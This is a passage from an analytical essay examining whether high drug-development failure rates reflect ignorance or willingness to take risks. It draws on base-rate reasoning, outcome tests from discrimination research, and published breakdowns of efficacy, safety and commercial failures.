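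Raleigh, of the venture capital firm Atlas Venture, describes this pressure in *Frameworks for Decision-Making & Lessons Learned from "Failing Fast"* (2025). Missing a target can be "existential" for a company with a single programme, and people who have given years to a drug hate to lose it. She thinks companies make especially poor decisions when they are short of money and have no other programmes. A company with several programmes can stop one more easily. Nimbus Therapeutics shut down 70% of its programmes between 2016 and 2022, for scientific and commercial reasons, and moved its staff to the rest. Raleigh advises companies to write down what a good result would look like before they see the data.

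Some companies can also profit from advancing a drug that is never approved. A column in Clinical Leader (2026) says many start-ups plan to use a successful Phase I trial to raise money or license their drug to someone else, and argues that this favours speed and volume over rigour. Such a company needs its drug to look promising for only a year or two. A manager whose bonus depends on moving a drug into the next phase has much the same incentive. Careful buyers should pay less for a drug with weak evidence, which limits the problem, but only if they can recognise that the evidence is weak.

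Other pressures make companies too cautious. A manager who oversees ten candidates in a career, each with a 6.7% chance of approval, has an even chance of seeing none approved. For a company with 50 such candidates, that chance is about 3%. The company can therefore take risks that its managers may prefer to avoid, because a long run of failures looks the same whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent. Pedro Cuatrecasas, in an older review for the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, blamed the industry's low productivity mainly on corporate policies that discourage innovation, including an obsession with blockbusters and a habit of dropping compounds for nontechnical reasons. *Pharma Plays it Safe, Biotech Sells Complexity*, an opinion piece, argues that large companies defend the areas they know while small ones sell unexplored ideas.

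These accounts rely more on experience than on measurement, and it's hard to say in which direction the average company errs. But they make it unlikely that the failure rate simply reflects a rational choice about risk. The biotechnology investor David Grainger thinks drug developers already have the data to make much smarter decisions but organisational bias stops them, according to Timmerman Report's *You Have Chosen Poorly* (2023). If he is right, some failures come from companies carrying on when they had the information they needed to stop, rather than from ignorance or deliberate risk-taking.

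### Groenen's "economic equilibrium"

Peter Groenen responded to Filipova and colleagues' study with an economic argument in a letter to the journal that published it. According to their reply, *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, September 2026), Groenen sees persistent attrition as an "economic equilibrium" that companies' fail-fast strategies, rising regulatory standards and increasingly difficult biology help to maintain.

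The break-even rule suggests how such an equilibrium could work. If better science doubled every candidate's chance of success, a candidate that once had a 3% chance would have a 6% chance and clear the 5% threshold, so the company would start testing it. As more candidates like this entered trials, the average success rate could fall back to about where it began, even though the company would win more approvals than before. On this view, attrition could have stayed high for six decades while the science improved.

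Groenen supports a similar claim partly with Kola and Landis's finding that poor pharmacokinetics accounted for about 40% of attrition in 1991 and less than 10% in 2000. Groenen infers that failures shifted to other causes instead of disappearing. Filipova and colleagues reply that Kola and Landis suggested this shift only as a possibility.

Some movement of this kind would happen even if companies' appetite for risk stayed the same. Suppose 90 of 100 drugs fail, 36 of them because of poor pharmacokinetics. Ten of the other 64 drugs succeed, or about 16%. If chemists solved the pharmacokinetic problem completely and the rescued drugs then did as well as the rest, 16 of the 100 would succeed. Attrition would still be 84%, because most of the rescued drugs would fail for another reason. Economics might explain why attrition did not fall even that far, but so might harder diseases or inconsistent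 data.

One of Filipova and colleagues' two main objections to the equilibrium is that the sources Groenen cites are about the declining efficiency of drug research and do not measure how much economics and biology each contribute to attrition. This objection succeeds. Groenen's mechanism is plausible, but nobody can say how much of the failure rate it explains without knowing what chance of success companies required and whether they accepted worse odds as their science improved.

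Their other objection is that economics alone does not explain why safety, efficacy and pharmacokinetics dominate the recorded reasons for failure. This would be a strong reply to someone who thought companies were mostly abandoning good drugs for business reasons. Such decisions may have become more common. Xtalks' *Clinical Trial Failures of 2026* cites an analysis in which terminations of industry-sponsored Phase II and III trials roughly doubled between 2013 and 2023, with more late-stage trials ending for business reasons. But even if that trend continued, biological failures could remain the majority.

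The objection does not work against the stronger version of the risk-appetite reading, because the records show why companies stop trials and that version is about why they start them. A company can expect a drug to fail for biological reasons and still have good reason to test it.

Groenen's explanation of those failures is also less purely economic than the word "equilibrium" suggests. According to the reply, he blames inadequate efficacy largely on an incomplete understanding of human disease and on development decisions, such as pursuing a target without enough evidence that it matters in the disease. Filipova and colleagues answer that his sources don't show these causes to be more important than differences between species. That dispute matters a great deal for deciding whether to replace animal tests, but less for the view that failure rates measure ignorance, since a company that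 chose the wrong target because nobody understood the disease was ignorant too.

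## Why the failure rate alone cannot decide the question

A company that fails nine times in ten may be bad at picking drugs, willing to test drugs it expects to fail, or working on a disease for which almost nothing works. People often infer one of these causes from the failure rate alone. Ewart, Apostolou and colleagues (2022), in *Performance assessment and economic analysis of a human Liver-Chip for predictive toxicology*, write that failure is common because preclinical models have limited predictive validity. Chancellor infers from a falling success rate that companies are more willing to take risks. Either explanation may be right about the industry, but the rate is not enough to establish it.

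### The formula

Call a candidate good if it would win approval once a company tested it in people, and bad if it would not. A company's success rate is then:

success rate = *bT* / (*bT* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

The *base rate*, *b*, is the share of good candidates among those the company could take into human trials. The company takes a share *T* of the good candidates and a share *F* of the bad ones into trials. The top of the fraction represents the good candidates in trials, and the bottom represents all the candidates in trials.

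*T* and *F* both depend on the company's threshold and on its predictor, meaning the tests and judgement it uses to estimate each candidate's chances. If the company lowers its threshold, *T* and *F* rise together because more candidates of both kinds get through. If its predictor discriminates better, the company can raise *T* without raising *F*. The success rate depends on the base rate, the predictor's discrimination and the threshold, so we cannot work out all three from the success rate alone.

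The formula comes from medical testing, where doctors use it to estimate how many patients with a positive result have the disease. In *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, Kane and Kimmelman (2021) apply it to laboratory research on cancer, which they compare to a "diagnostic machine" for deciding which ideas deserve a clinical trial. They use results from a project that set out to repeat experiments from 50 influential cancer papers. By a generous count of the attempts that the project finished, 47% of the findings held up. If one in ten of the ideas entering the machine is true, that result means a true idea is eight times as likely to pass as a false one, but if three in ten are true, it is only twice as likely. The same 47% could therefore come from fairly informative experiments or weakly informative ones, and Kane and Kimmelman say they would need to know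 more about the base rate and the rejected ideas to tell which.

Even good tests can produce a high failure rate when few of the ideas tested are correct. Hingorani, Kuan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, imagine researchers who pair proteins with diseases at random, looking for proteins that a drug could usefully act on. They assume that about 100 of the 20,000 human genes help cause any given disease, so one pairing in 200 is correct. In every 1,000 pairings, an experiment that detects 80% of the correct ones and wrongly accepts 5% of the others would accept four of the five correct pairings and about 50 wrong ones. Only 7.4% of the accepted pairings would be correct, close to the industry's success rate in Chancellor's data.

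This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hingorani and colleagues assume that choosing the wrong target is the only reason drugs fail in trials, and their answer depends heavily on the number of causal genes per disease. If there were 1,000, 46% of the accepted pairings would be correct, but if there were ten, fewer than 1% would be. Still, the calculation shows that an impressive test is compatible with a 93% failure rate.

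Supporters of the ignorance reading could fairly reply that a low base rate is itself a kind of ignorance. Kane and Kimmelman expect the base rate to be very low in Alzheimer's disease, where researchers have few well-developed ideas, and higher in haemophilia, where they understand the causes. How much of the ignorance shows up in the base rate rather than the predictor depends partly on which compounds are counted. If the pool includes every compound a chemist could make, the base rate is tiny and the chemist's intuition is part of the predictor. If it includes only the compounds that survived animal tests, the base rate is higher and less of the selection is left to the predictor.

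### Two companies with the same record

Suppose two companies each have 1,000 candidates, of which 50 are good, so the base rate is 5% for both.

Suppose two companies each have 50 good drug candidates and 950 bad ones. Company A has a weak predictor and a strict threshold. It takes forward 19% of its good candidates and 9% of its bad ones, an average of 9.5 good and 85.5 bad, or 95 in total. Company B has a strong predictor and a lax threshold. It takes forward 95% of its good candidates and 45% of its bad ones, an average of 47.5 good and 427.5 bad, or 475 in total. Both companies have a failure rate of 90%.

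Company B's predictor is much better than Company A's at telling good candidates from bad ones. A standard measure of this ability is the AUC, which is the chance that a predictor scores a randomly chosen good candidate higher than a randomly chosen bad one. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. If each company's scores follow bell curves of equal width for good and bad candidates, the AUC is about 0.63 at Company A and 0.89 at Company B.

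Company B also ends up with five times as many drugs. Company A misses 40.5 good ones, which its attrition rate doesn't count. Kane and Kimmelman point out that the harm from such misses varies. In a crowded field like lung cancer, a competing laboratory may pick up an idea that another has dropped, but in neglected diseases or childhood cancers there may be no one to do so.

If both companies tighten their thresholds until only 5% of bad candidates get through, Company B tests 27.5 good candidates and 47.5 bad ones, and its success rate rises to about 37%. Company A tests about six good candidates and the same 47.5 bad ones, and its success rate rises only to 11%. Being choosier does little to lower Company A's failure rate, because it doesn't know which candidates to drop. Company B could have had a much lower failure rate, but it would have missed 20 good drugs.

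### Average and marginal candidates

A company's willingness to take risks shows in the worst candidate it accepts, but its success rate averages over all the candidates it accepts. At Company A's original cutoff, a good candidate is 1.67 times as likely as a bad one to get exactly that score. Bad candidates outnumber good ones 19 to one before screening, so the odds that a candidate at the cutoff is good are 1.67 to 19, or a chance of about 8%. At Company B's cutoff, a good candidate is only 0.26 times as likely as a bad one to get exactly that score, which lowers the chance to about 1.4%. Company B is far more willing to test candidates that are unlikely to succeed, even though the average accepted candidate has a 10% chance at both companies.

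The table shows what each company would do at three thresholds. The middle one is the break-even chance from the earlier example, where the expected cost was $60 million and the drug was worth $1.2 billion.

| Chance of the marginal candidate | Company A tests | Company A's success rate | Company B tests | Company B's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 95 | 10% | 150 | 24% |
| 5% | 418 | 7% | 219 | 19% |
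| 1.4% | 996 | 5% | 475 | 10% |

If Company B were as strict as Company A, it would succeed 24% of the time, 14 percentage points more often than Company A, and its better prediction would account for the whole difference. If Company A were as bold as Company B, it would test nearly every drug candidate it had, and its success rate would fall to the base rate. By the break-even rule, Company A is too cautious and Company B is too reckless, but an investor comparing their attrition rates would see no reason to prefer either.

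The failure rate is much more useful to someone who also knows the company's base rate and threshold. Suppose a company has a base rate of 5%, follows the 5% break-even rule and succeeds 10% of the time. If its scores follow bell curves, its predictor must have an AUC of about 0.74. Even a rough limit on the threshold would help. Company B's record depends on testing hundreds of candidates that lose money on average, and a company that wanted to stay in business would eventually stop. So the better one thinks drug companies' predictors are, the more reckless, over-optimistic or unlucky in their pool of candidates one must also think they are. But nobody outside a company knows its base rate, and few know its threshold.

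### What the rate does prove

A high failure rate does prove that drug developers are ignorant of something. With a perfect predictor of which drugs work, a company would test only those drugs, however willing it was to take risks. Its only failures would be strategic terminations, in which a company drops a candidate for commercial, funding or portfolio reasons. Filipova and colleagues found that biological reasons for failure dominate in all 36 of their datasets, so real predictors must fall well short of perfection.

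A high failure rate does not refute the risk-appetite reading, because its defenders rarely claim that companies know in advance which drugs will fail. To show that developers are bad at prediction, and not just imperfect, supporters of the ignorance reading need evidence about how well developers rank their candidate drugs.

### Expected failures and unexpected ones

A company can have good calibration and poor discrimination, or the reverse. A weather forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 10% of days, is well calibrated but can't tell wet days from dry ones. Similarly, if Company A estimates each candidate's chance of approval correctly, it gets about the ten approvals it expects from its 95 trials, even though it overlooks four-fifths of its good drugs.

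Company B might have terrible calibration. Suppose its executives want to follow the 5% break-even rule, but its scientists are so optimistic that they give a 5% chance to candidates whose real chance is 1.4%. If they exaggerate every candidate's chances consistently, they still rank the candidates just as well, and the AUC remains 0.89. Company B would test the same 475 candidates and fail just as often, but its executives would think they were being prudent. An outsider could not tell whether the company was too optimistic or willing to take more risk.

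Even the marginal candidate's real chance of success therefore shows only how much risk the company actually took. To learn how much risk it was willing to take, one would need the estimate its executives had at the time.

Poor calibration and poor discrimination also have different remedies. A company that records its forecasts can discover that its "20%" candidates succeed 10% of the time and halve its estimates, but halving every estimate leaves the candidates in the same order. To rank them better, the company needs new information, such as results from a more realistic disease model.

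Some indirect evidence suggests that companies discount published results. Two large drug companies, Bayer and Amgen, tried to repeat published animal experiments and reported in 2012 that fewer than a quarter held up. Kane and Kimmelman infer from the decision to repeat the work that companies know many preclinical reports are unreliable. That seems right, but a company can distrust other people's experiments and still trust its own too much.

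### The same problem in lending and policing

Economists met this difficulty decades ago when they tried to detect racial bias. Gary Becker proposed a method now called the *outcome test*. If a bank's minority borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers, the bank has probably been lending only to exceptionally reliable minority applicants, which suggests it holds them to a higher standard. Researchers have since applied the test to police searches. If searches of one group turn up drugs or weapons less often, officers may be searching that group on weaker grounds.

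*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives a simple example of how average success rates can mislead. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance, and officers can tell which drivers are which. The officers search anyone with at least a 10% chance, whatever their race. They find contraband on 75% of the white drivers they search and 50% of the black drivers, so the outcome test, which compares these rates, suggests a bias against black drivers that does not exist. To measure the officers' threshold, the test would need to compare drivers who only just met it, but it averages over everyone searched. This is the problem of *infra-marginality*, and inferring drug companies' appetite for risk from their average success rate is the same mistake.

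Even together, the search rate and the success rate may not show which group officers treat more harshly. Simoiu and colleagues construct two cases in which officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. In the first case, officers are harder on red drivers, searching them when the chance of contraband is at least 30%, compared with 35% for blue drivers. In the second, they are harder on blue drivers, with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers. Both cases produce the same rates because officers in the second can more easily tell guilty blue drivers from innocent ones.

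To get round this, Simoiu and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates the thresholds and the spread of the drivers' chances together. They fitted it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina, and found that the outcome test can mislead in practice as well as in theory. But they had to add the assumptions that the drivers' chances follow a particular family of curves and that race and police department affect those curves separately. Someone could build a similar model of companies and diseases, but the results would depend on assumptions that nobody can check without testing the rejected drugs.

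Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, developed a test that needs weaker assumptions. They proved that if decision-makers accept fewer people from one group, and those they accept succeed more often, then that group must face a higher threshold. This holds if the group's share of people steadily rises, or steadily falls, as the estimated chance of success increases. Gaebler and Goel expect this condition to be roughly true when members of both groups are about equally hard to judge, and their data on lending, education and criminal justice mostly fit it. They applied the test to 2.8 million police stops in California and found widespread bias in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

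For drug companies, the condition itself is in dispute. In the middle row of the table above, Company A tests more candidates than Company B and succeeds less often. The combined test would indicate that Company A has the lower threshold, but both companies accept candidates down to a 5% chance of success. Company A tests more because its weak predictor rates most candidates as about average.

*Organizational Scope and Investment* compared large established firms with smaller ones that had not yet developed a drug successfully, using 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. The small firms were more likely to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II, but their Phase II results were much less promising and their drugs were less likely to reach Phase III. Lower thresholds for advancing a drug would explain this pattern, perhaps because some small firms had nothing else to work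 on. The pattern might also arise if both kinds of firm had the same threshold but the small ones were worse at interpreting Phase I results.

Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, use similar reasoning to compare novel drugs with those that closely resemble earlier ones. They followed 17,630 conventional small-molecule drugs from preclinical research in the United States. Companies took 7,938 of them into human trials, and the FDA approved 1,379. Among candidates for the same disease in the same year, companies were less likely to test the more novel ones in humans, but the novel drugs that won approval earned more. Frankel and colleagues conclude that companies hold novel drugs to a stricter standard, partly because they are harder to evaluate and partly because rivals can profit from what a trial reveals.

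If so, companies are less willing to pursue scientific long shots than some supporters of the risk-appetite reading think. But the inference uses revenue in place of the success rate, and novel drugs might earn more because they face fewer competitors, even if the threshold were the same. Frankel and colleagues include the difference in predictability in their model, which is better than ignoring it, and they acknowledge that a combination of other factors could explain the pattern.

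Commercial motives complicate comparisons between firms, because firms consider expected profits as well as the science when they choose which compounds to test. *A Breath of Fresh Air?* (Arora, Gambardella and colleagues, 2009) compares the innovative performance of biotechnology firms and established drug companies, using more than 3,000 projects from 1980 to 1994. It models how each firm chose its compounds, because otherwise a difference in commercial strategy could look like a difference in ability.

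### How economists separated skill from thresholds

The clearest demonstration that ignorance can be separated from willingness to take risks comes from hospital X-rays. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) studied how radiologists diagnosed pneumonia from 5.5 million chest X-rays taken in the emergency departments of American veterans' hospitals. Radiologists at the 90th percentile of diagnosis rates diagnosed pneumonia in 12.3% of patients, compared with 8.9% for those at the 10th percentile. The first group may have been more worried about missing a case, which would be a difference in thresholds, or some radiologists may have been better at reading X-rays.

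Two features of the hospitals made it possible to find out. Patients were matched with radiologists almost at random, so all the radiologists had similar patients. Patients whose pneumonia was missed also tended to come back. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient went home without a diagnosis and returned with pneumonia within ten days.

Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases, so some must be less skilled than others. A difference in skill can also be detected when a radiologist diagnoses fewer patients than a colleague. If she diagnoses two fewer in every hundred, her stricter threshold can account for at most two extra misses. If she misses three more, she must be worse at telling who is ill.

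Chan and colleagues then estimated a full model, which needs further assumptions about the radiologists' information and aims. In the model, differences in skill explain 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. The correlation between what a radiologist perceives and the patient's true condition is 0.76 near the bottom of the skill range and 0.93 near the top. Radiologists behave as if missing a case were, on average, almost seven times as bad as treating a healthy patient.

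Because missing a case is so harmful, a radiologist who is unsure of her judgement is right to diagnose more people. An observer might think she is more cautious than a more skilled colleague, even though both care equally about missing a case. Chan and colleagues therefore warn that forcing all radiologists to diagnose at the same rate could leave patients worse off.

Drug companies may respond to poor information in a similar way. In the earlier break-even example, missing a good drug costs $1.14 billion in lost profit, and testing a bad one costs $60 million. Company A's weak predictor therefore leads it to test 418 candidates at the break-even threshold, while Company B tests 219. Some apparent boldness would then be a sensible reaction to ignorance. This doesn't always happen, since at the 8% threshold the weak predictor leads Company A to test fewer candidates than Company B. But ignorance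 and willingness to take risks can both contribute to the same failure. A company may decide that a long shot is worth the risk when the drug is a long shot because nobody knows enough to predict the result better.

No one can repeat the radiology study with drugs, because companies don't receive their candidates at random. There is also no equivalent of a diagnosis ten days later to show that a company rejected a good drug. Researchers need other ways to learn what the success rate leaves out.

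### Evidence that could decide

The recorded reasons for failure can separate strategic terminations from *efficacy failures*, in which a drug does not work well enough in patients, and *safety failures*, in which it harms patients or might harm them. This would show what developers failed to establish beforehand, and how many failures would have happened even if they could predict biology perfectly. It would not show whether the company expected the drug to fail.

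Changes in prediction or incentives can reveal more about the drugs a company only just decides to test. Suppose a company's incentives change while its science stays the same, and it starts testing 100 more drugs a year. If three of those win approval, such borderline drugs have roughly a 3% chance, whatever the company's average success rate. In *Firm Boundaries and Incentives*, for example, Da Rin, Larson and Testoni (2025) found that when companies began to tie managers' pay to moving projects forward, the managers advanced more of their companies' own drugs into trials, and less promising ones. If a company gets a better predictor while its incentives stay the same, the change in its results can show how much poor prediction had hurt them.

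Forecasts written down before a trial are the most direct evidence, because researchers can check them for both calibration and discrimination. But they usually cover only drugs that a company has already decided to test, and a company that predicts well will have dropped the obvious failures by then. Forecasters ranking the remaining candidates may therefore look less skilled than they are.

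## What drugs fail from: efficacy, safety or business reasons

The reasons companies give for dropping drugs are easier to collect than their forecasts or thresholds, so both sides of the dispute rely on them. The usual summary, that most failed drugs are dropped because they don't work rather than because they do harm, is about right for drugs that reach large trials. There is much less evidence about the larger group that enters Phase I.

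### Drugs in their last trials

*Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) followed 640 new drugs that entered pivotal trials between 1998 and 2008. Pivotal trials, usually in Phase III, are meant to supply the main evidence for a drug's approval application. By 2015, 344 of the drugs (54%) had failed, according to public sources and commercial databases.

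Of the 344 failures, 195 (57%) were for lack of efficacy, 59 (17%) for safety, and 74 (22%) for commercial or other reasons. The researchers could not find a reason for the remaining 16. Of all 640 drugs that entered pivotal trials, about 30% failed for lack of efficacy, 9% for safety, 12% for commercial or other reasons, and 2.5% for unknown reasons. The other 46% won approval somewhere.

Nearly half of these drugs succeeded, because the weaker candidates had already dropped out in Phases I and II. But the reasons for failure are close to those in the longer record. Efficacy and safety together account for 74% of the failures, compared with Filipova and colleagues' average of 77% for biological reasons.

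The reasons drugs fail vary by disease and company size. Lack of efficacy caused 71% of the failures in neurology but only 45% of those in cardiovascular disease, where safety caused 26%. Companies with annual revenue below $1 billion dropped 32% of their failed drugs for commercial reasons, compared with 12% at larger companies. Safety caused a smaller share of failures at the smaller companies, perhaps because some ran out of money before testing their drugs long enough to find harm.

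### Failures in earlier phases

Other counts of late failures give similar results. *Phase II and phase III failures* (Harrison, 2016) found that lack of efficacy caused about half of the failures in those phases from 2013 to 2015. Shih (2018) put the share at a fairly steady 50% to 60% between 2008 and 2015. *Phase II failures* (Arrowsmith, 2011) gives reasons for 87 drugs that failed in Phase II. The newsletter Deep Phenotype reports Arrowsmith's Phase III figures in *Sources & Evidence*, its notes on why drugs fail.

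| Failures counted | Efficacy | Safety | Business reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrowsmith, Phase II, 2008–2010 | 51% | 19% | 29% |
| Deep Phenotype, citing Arrowsmith, Phase III, 2007–2010 | 66% | 21% | 7% |
| Hwang and colleagues, drugs entering pivotal trials 1998–2008 | 57% | 17% | 22% |

None of these counts covers Phase I, where most failures now happen. Phase I trials often use healthy volunteers, who have no disease for the drug to treat, so we should expect more safety failures there. The little evidence available supports this. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (Cook et al., 2014) reviewed the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010. According to BioPharma Dive, safety problems caused 62% of the failures in Phase I. The article's figures for later trials are loosely worded, but they seem to mean that safety caused 35% of failures in the first,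 smaller Phase II trials and 12% in the larger ones that followed.

These numbers can be used to estimate roughly why drugs fail across all of clinical development. In Chancellor's data, 933 of every 1,000 programmes fail, 527 of them in Phase I. If AstraZeneca's 62% held for Phase I across the industry and Arrowsmith's shares held for Phases II and III, about 404 of the 933 failures, or 43%, would be for safety. About 214 would be for lack of efficacy in Phases II and III, so lack of efficacy might not be the most common reason for failure.

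The true safety share is probably lower than 43%. AstraZeneca is only one company, and Chancellor thinks companies now use Phase I to drop drugs that show little sign of working. But even if safety caused just 30% of Phase I failures, it would cause about 25% of all failures. Hwang and colleagues' 17% is therefore probably too low an estimate of how often drugs entering human trials turn out to be unsafe.

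### Stopped trials and failed drugs

The doubling in terminated trials that Xtalks reported seems to point to a different cause of failure. It comes from a study in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* of 3,180 trials that sponsors terminated between 2013 and 2023. Harrison is one of the study's authors. Epistemic AI (2026), a company that sells AI tools to drug developers, announced the study in January 2026. The company says the "rate of late-stage terminations" rose from 11% to 22%, mostly because of business decisions such as mergers and changes of priority, and that these decisions have overtaken lack of efficacy as the leading cause of "trial failures".

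The announcement does not explain what the 11% and 22% are percentages of. The most natural reading is that sponsors used to stop 11% of their Phase II and III trials early, for any reason, and now stop 22%. If so, 22% is not the share of trials, or of drugs, stopped for strategic reasons.

Other counts make a figure of around 20% believable. Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) lists 1,002 terminated and 4,364 completed industry trials for 2025, so about 19% of the trials that ended that year ended early. Citeline's report on 2023 gives 1,030 and 4,295, also about 19%. These counts include Phase I, so they can't confirm the 22%, but they show no sign that terminations have kept rising since the study ended. However, SelectScience's *Breast cancer tops most-studied diseases list for fourth year* reports a finding by Phesi, a data vendor, that 31% of trials were terminated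 in Phase II in 2024, up from about 20% before the pandemic.

The doubling also depends on the starting point. An older analysis in Applied Clinical Trials found that sponsors terminated 18% of industry Phase II and III cancer trials that began between 2002 and 2011. Cancer trials may be unusual, but if other trials had a similar rate, 11% was a low starting point.

A drug can fail without its trial being terminated. When a trial runs to its planned end and shows no benefit, databases record it as completed. Xtalks describes a Phase III trial of ampreloxetine, a drug for people whose blood pressure falls when they stand up. The trial missed its main goal, and Theravance, the sponsor, then stopped developing the drug. A study of trials that stopped early would miss this efficacy failure.

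In a hypothetical set of 100 late-stage trials, 22 stop early, ten of them for business reasons and five for lack of efficacy. Of the 78 that finish, 30 show no benefit. Business reasons cause twice as many terminations as lack of efficacy, but 35 trials fail to show that a drug works and only ten end for business reasons. Epistemic AI's finding could therefore be true even if most late-stage failures are due to lack of efficacy.

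Counting terminated trials can also overstate the number of failed drugs. A company that abandons one drug may stop several trials of it. A company that can't recruit enough patients may stop a trial and start again with a better design, which Deep Phenotype says is the usual response. The study is evidence that business decisions now end more trials, but it doesn't update Hwang and colleagues' breakdown of why drugs fail.

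### When a toxic drug fails for efficacy

Efficacy and safety failures would be hard to separate even with a perfect count of drugs, because a drug's benefits and harms both depend on the dose. Suppose a cancer drug shrinks tumours at 100 milligrams a day, but patients can't tolerate more than 50. If the company runs its trial at 50 milligrams, it will see no benefit and record an efficacy failure, whereas at 100 it would record a safety failure. Either way, the company made the same mistake of expecting some dose to be both effective and tolerable.

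Deep Phenotype distinguishes this kind of efficacy failure from two others. In one, the drug acts on its target as intended, but the target doesn't matter in the disease. In the other, the trial is too small or badly designed to detect a benefit. Sun and colleagues (2022), whom the newsletter cites, argue that many drugs fail because they can't reach the diseased tissue in sufficient amounts without building up elsewhere. They support this with individual cases but don't estimate how many failures it explains, and nobody routinely collects the measurements needed for such an estimate.

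Toxicity may have limited the dose in some of the 195 efficacy failures that Hwang and colleagues counted. If that happened in 24 of them, or about one in eight, and they were reclassified, lack of efficacy would no longer account for a majority of the failures, though it would still be by far the largest category.

Some drugs that help patients also fail for efficacy. Sacks, Shamsuddin and colleagues (2014), in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval*, used the FDA's letters and reviews to study why it turned down drug applications when companies first submitted them between 2000 and 2012. According to Reuters Events, 20 of the drugs had beaten a placebo but were inferior to existing treatments. Other drugs narrowly miss a trial's statistical standard. In one trial that Xtalks describes, patients with high blood pressure in the lungs who took seralutinib could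 walk a median of 28.2 metres further in six minutes than before, compared with 13.5 metres on placebo. The drug might work modestly, or the difference might be luck. An efficacy failure may also mean that researchers gave too little of a useful molecule, or gave it to the wrong patients.

It is still reasonable to call an efficacy failure a failed forecast of benefit, as long as someone had forecast one. AstraZeneca's forecasts were sometimes very weak. *At AstraZeneca, Occasion for Introspection* (Krol, 2014) reports that in 40% of the projects closed for lack of efficacy, the teams had lacked either clear evidence linking the target to the disease or a well-validated animal model. The teams didn't understand the biology and the company went ahead anyway, so these failures reflect both ignorance and willingness to take risks.

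Developers might have predicted some of the failures by making better use of existing evidence. Medical Xpress (2024) describes an analysis in which trials stopped for poor efficacy or safety had less genetic evidence linking the drug's target to the disease. This suggests that developers could have ranked their candidates better, though weak genetic support doesn't show that any particular drug will fail.

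### Harm that nobody had time to find

Companies dropped nine in 100 late-stage drugs for safety, but more might have proved unsafe with further testing. When a drug fails for efficacy, the company stops giving it to patients, so any harm that would have appeared later goes unrecorded.

In Hwang and colleagues' data, 296 drugs won approval and 59 failed because of safety. The question of safety was more or less settled for these 355 drugs, and about 17% of them failed because of it. If the other 285 drugs would have failed for safety at the same rate, a rough estimate is that 17% of late-stage drugs were too dangerous to approve, nearly twice the recorded share.

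That correction could be wrong in either direction. Drugs that failed for efficacy may have been safer than average, because a drug that doesn't reach its target may have little effect of any kind, including harm. Or they may have been more dangerous than average, if toxicity kept their doses too low to work. Approved drugs may also turn out to be unsafe, since some harms appear only when many more people take them.

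Small trials are especially likely to miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, a Phase II trial that gives it to 200 patients has an 82% chance of recording no cases. With 3,000 patients, the chance falls to 5%. A drug dropped after Phase II may therefore look safe only because so few people took it.

How much harm is acceptable also depends on the benefit. Doctors will accept severe side effects from a drug that extends the lives of people with cancer, but not from a new pill for mild headaches. This may be why safety caused only 12% of the cancer failures in Hwang and colleagues' data, less than half its share of cardiovascular failures, even though many cancer drugs are highly toxic. A company that drops a toxic cancer drug for lack of efficacy might have kept the drug if it had worked better.

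*Safety failure* also covers more than injuries to patients. Of the 59 drugs, ten failed because of an increased risk of death and 18 because of serious effects such as cancer, stroke or sepsis. Five failed because of abnormal laboratory results and another five because of harm in long-term preclinical studies. For the remaining 21, the company did not disclose the problem or needed to do more safety tests, so some of those drugs may have been safe even though their sponsors never showed it.

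With these qualifications, a safety failure is a failed forecast of harm, and it may be better evidence of ignorance than an efficacy failure is. A company can sensibly test a drug that it thinks has a 90% chance of doing nothing, because an ineffective drug mainly costs it money. But regulators would not let it test a drug that it thought had a 90% chance of seriously injuring healthy volunteers. When serious harm appears in such a trial, it is therefore harder to argue that the developer expected it and went ahead anyway. This also makes safety failures the most directly relevant to whether AI developers can foresee harm.

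Developers can foresee some harm. Waring, Arrowsmith and colleagues (2015) studied compounds from four large companies in *An analysis of the attrition of drug candidates* and found a link between the compounds' physical and chemical properties and safety failures in trials. But they doubted that controlling those properties more tightly would do much to reduce attrition, and called for more work on safety. A low rate of safety failures in trials would not show that developers predict harm well, because preclinical tests may be rejecting almost every suspicious compound, including many safe ones.

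### What "strategic" covers

"Strategic termination" is the least reliable of the three labels because companies decide when to use it and outsiders can rarely check. Sponsors gave no specific reason for 24.1% of the trials they terminated between 2010 and 2021, according to Clinical Trials Arena. Hwang and colleagues could usually find a broad reason for a drug's failure, but they warn that sponsors often don't disclose the precise one.

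Companies also publish least about the drugs they say they dropped for business reasons. Researchers could find published trial results for about half of the efficacy and safety failures in Hwang and colleagues' study, but for only six of the 74 commercial ones. *The insufficient publication of early-phase clinical trials in oncology* found no full publication or report for 39% of early trials of abandoned cancer compounds, compared with 11% of trials that supported applications for approval in Europe. If weak results lay behind some of the business decisions, outsiders would be unlikely to find them.

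Applied Clinical Trials notes that sponsors very often stop one trial because another of their trials has had negative results or safety problems. The stopped trial may have produced no bad data itself, so the sponsor can truthfully list a business decision as the reason.

Efficacy failures recorded under other reasons would strengthen the claim that most late-stage drugs fail because they don't work well enough. If all 74 commercial failures and all 16 unexplained ones were really efficacy failures, the share due to efficacy would rise from 57% to 83%. That is surely too high, because companies do drop drugs for reasons that have little to do with how well they work. Joseph DiMasi, an economist at Tufts who studies the cost of drug development, said in Clinical Research News' *Quantifying Failure* (2013) that "it's not just safety and efficacy" and that a company must also decide whether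 a drug is worth the money.

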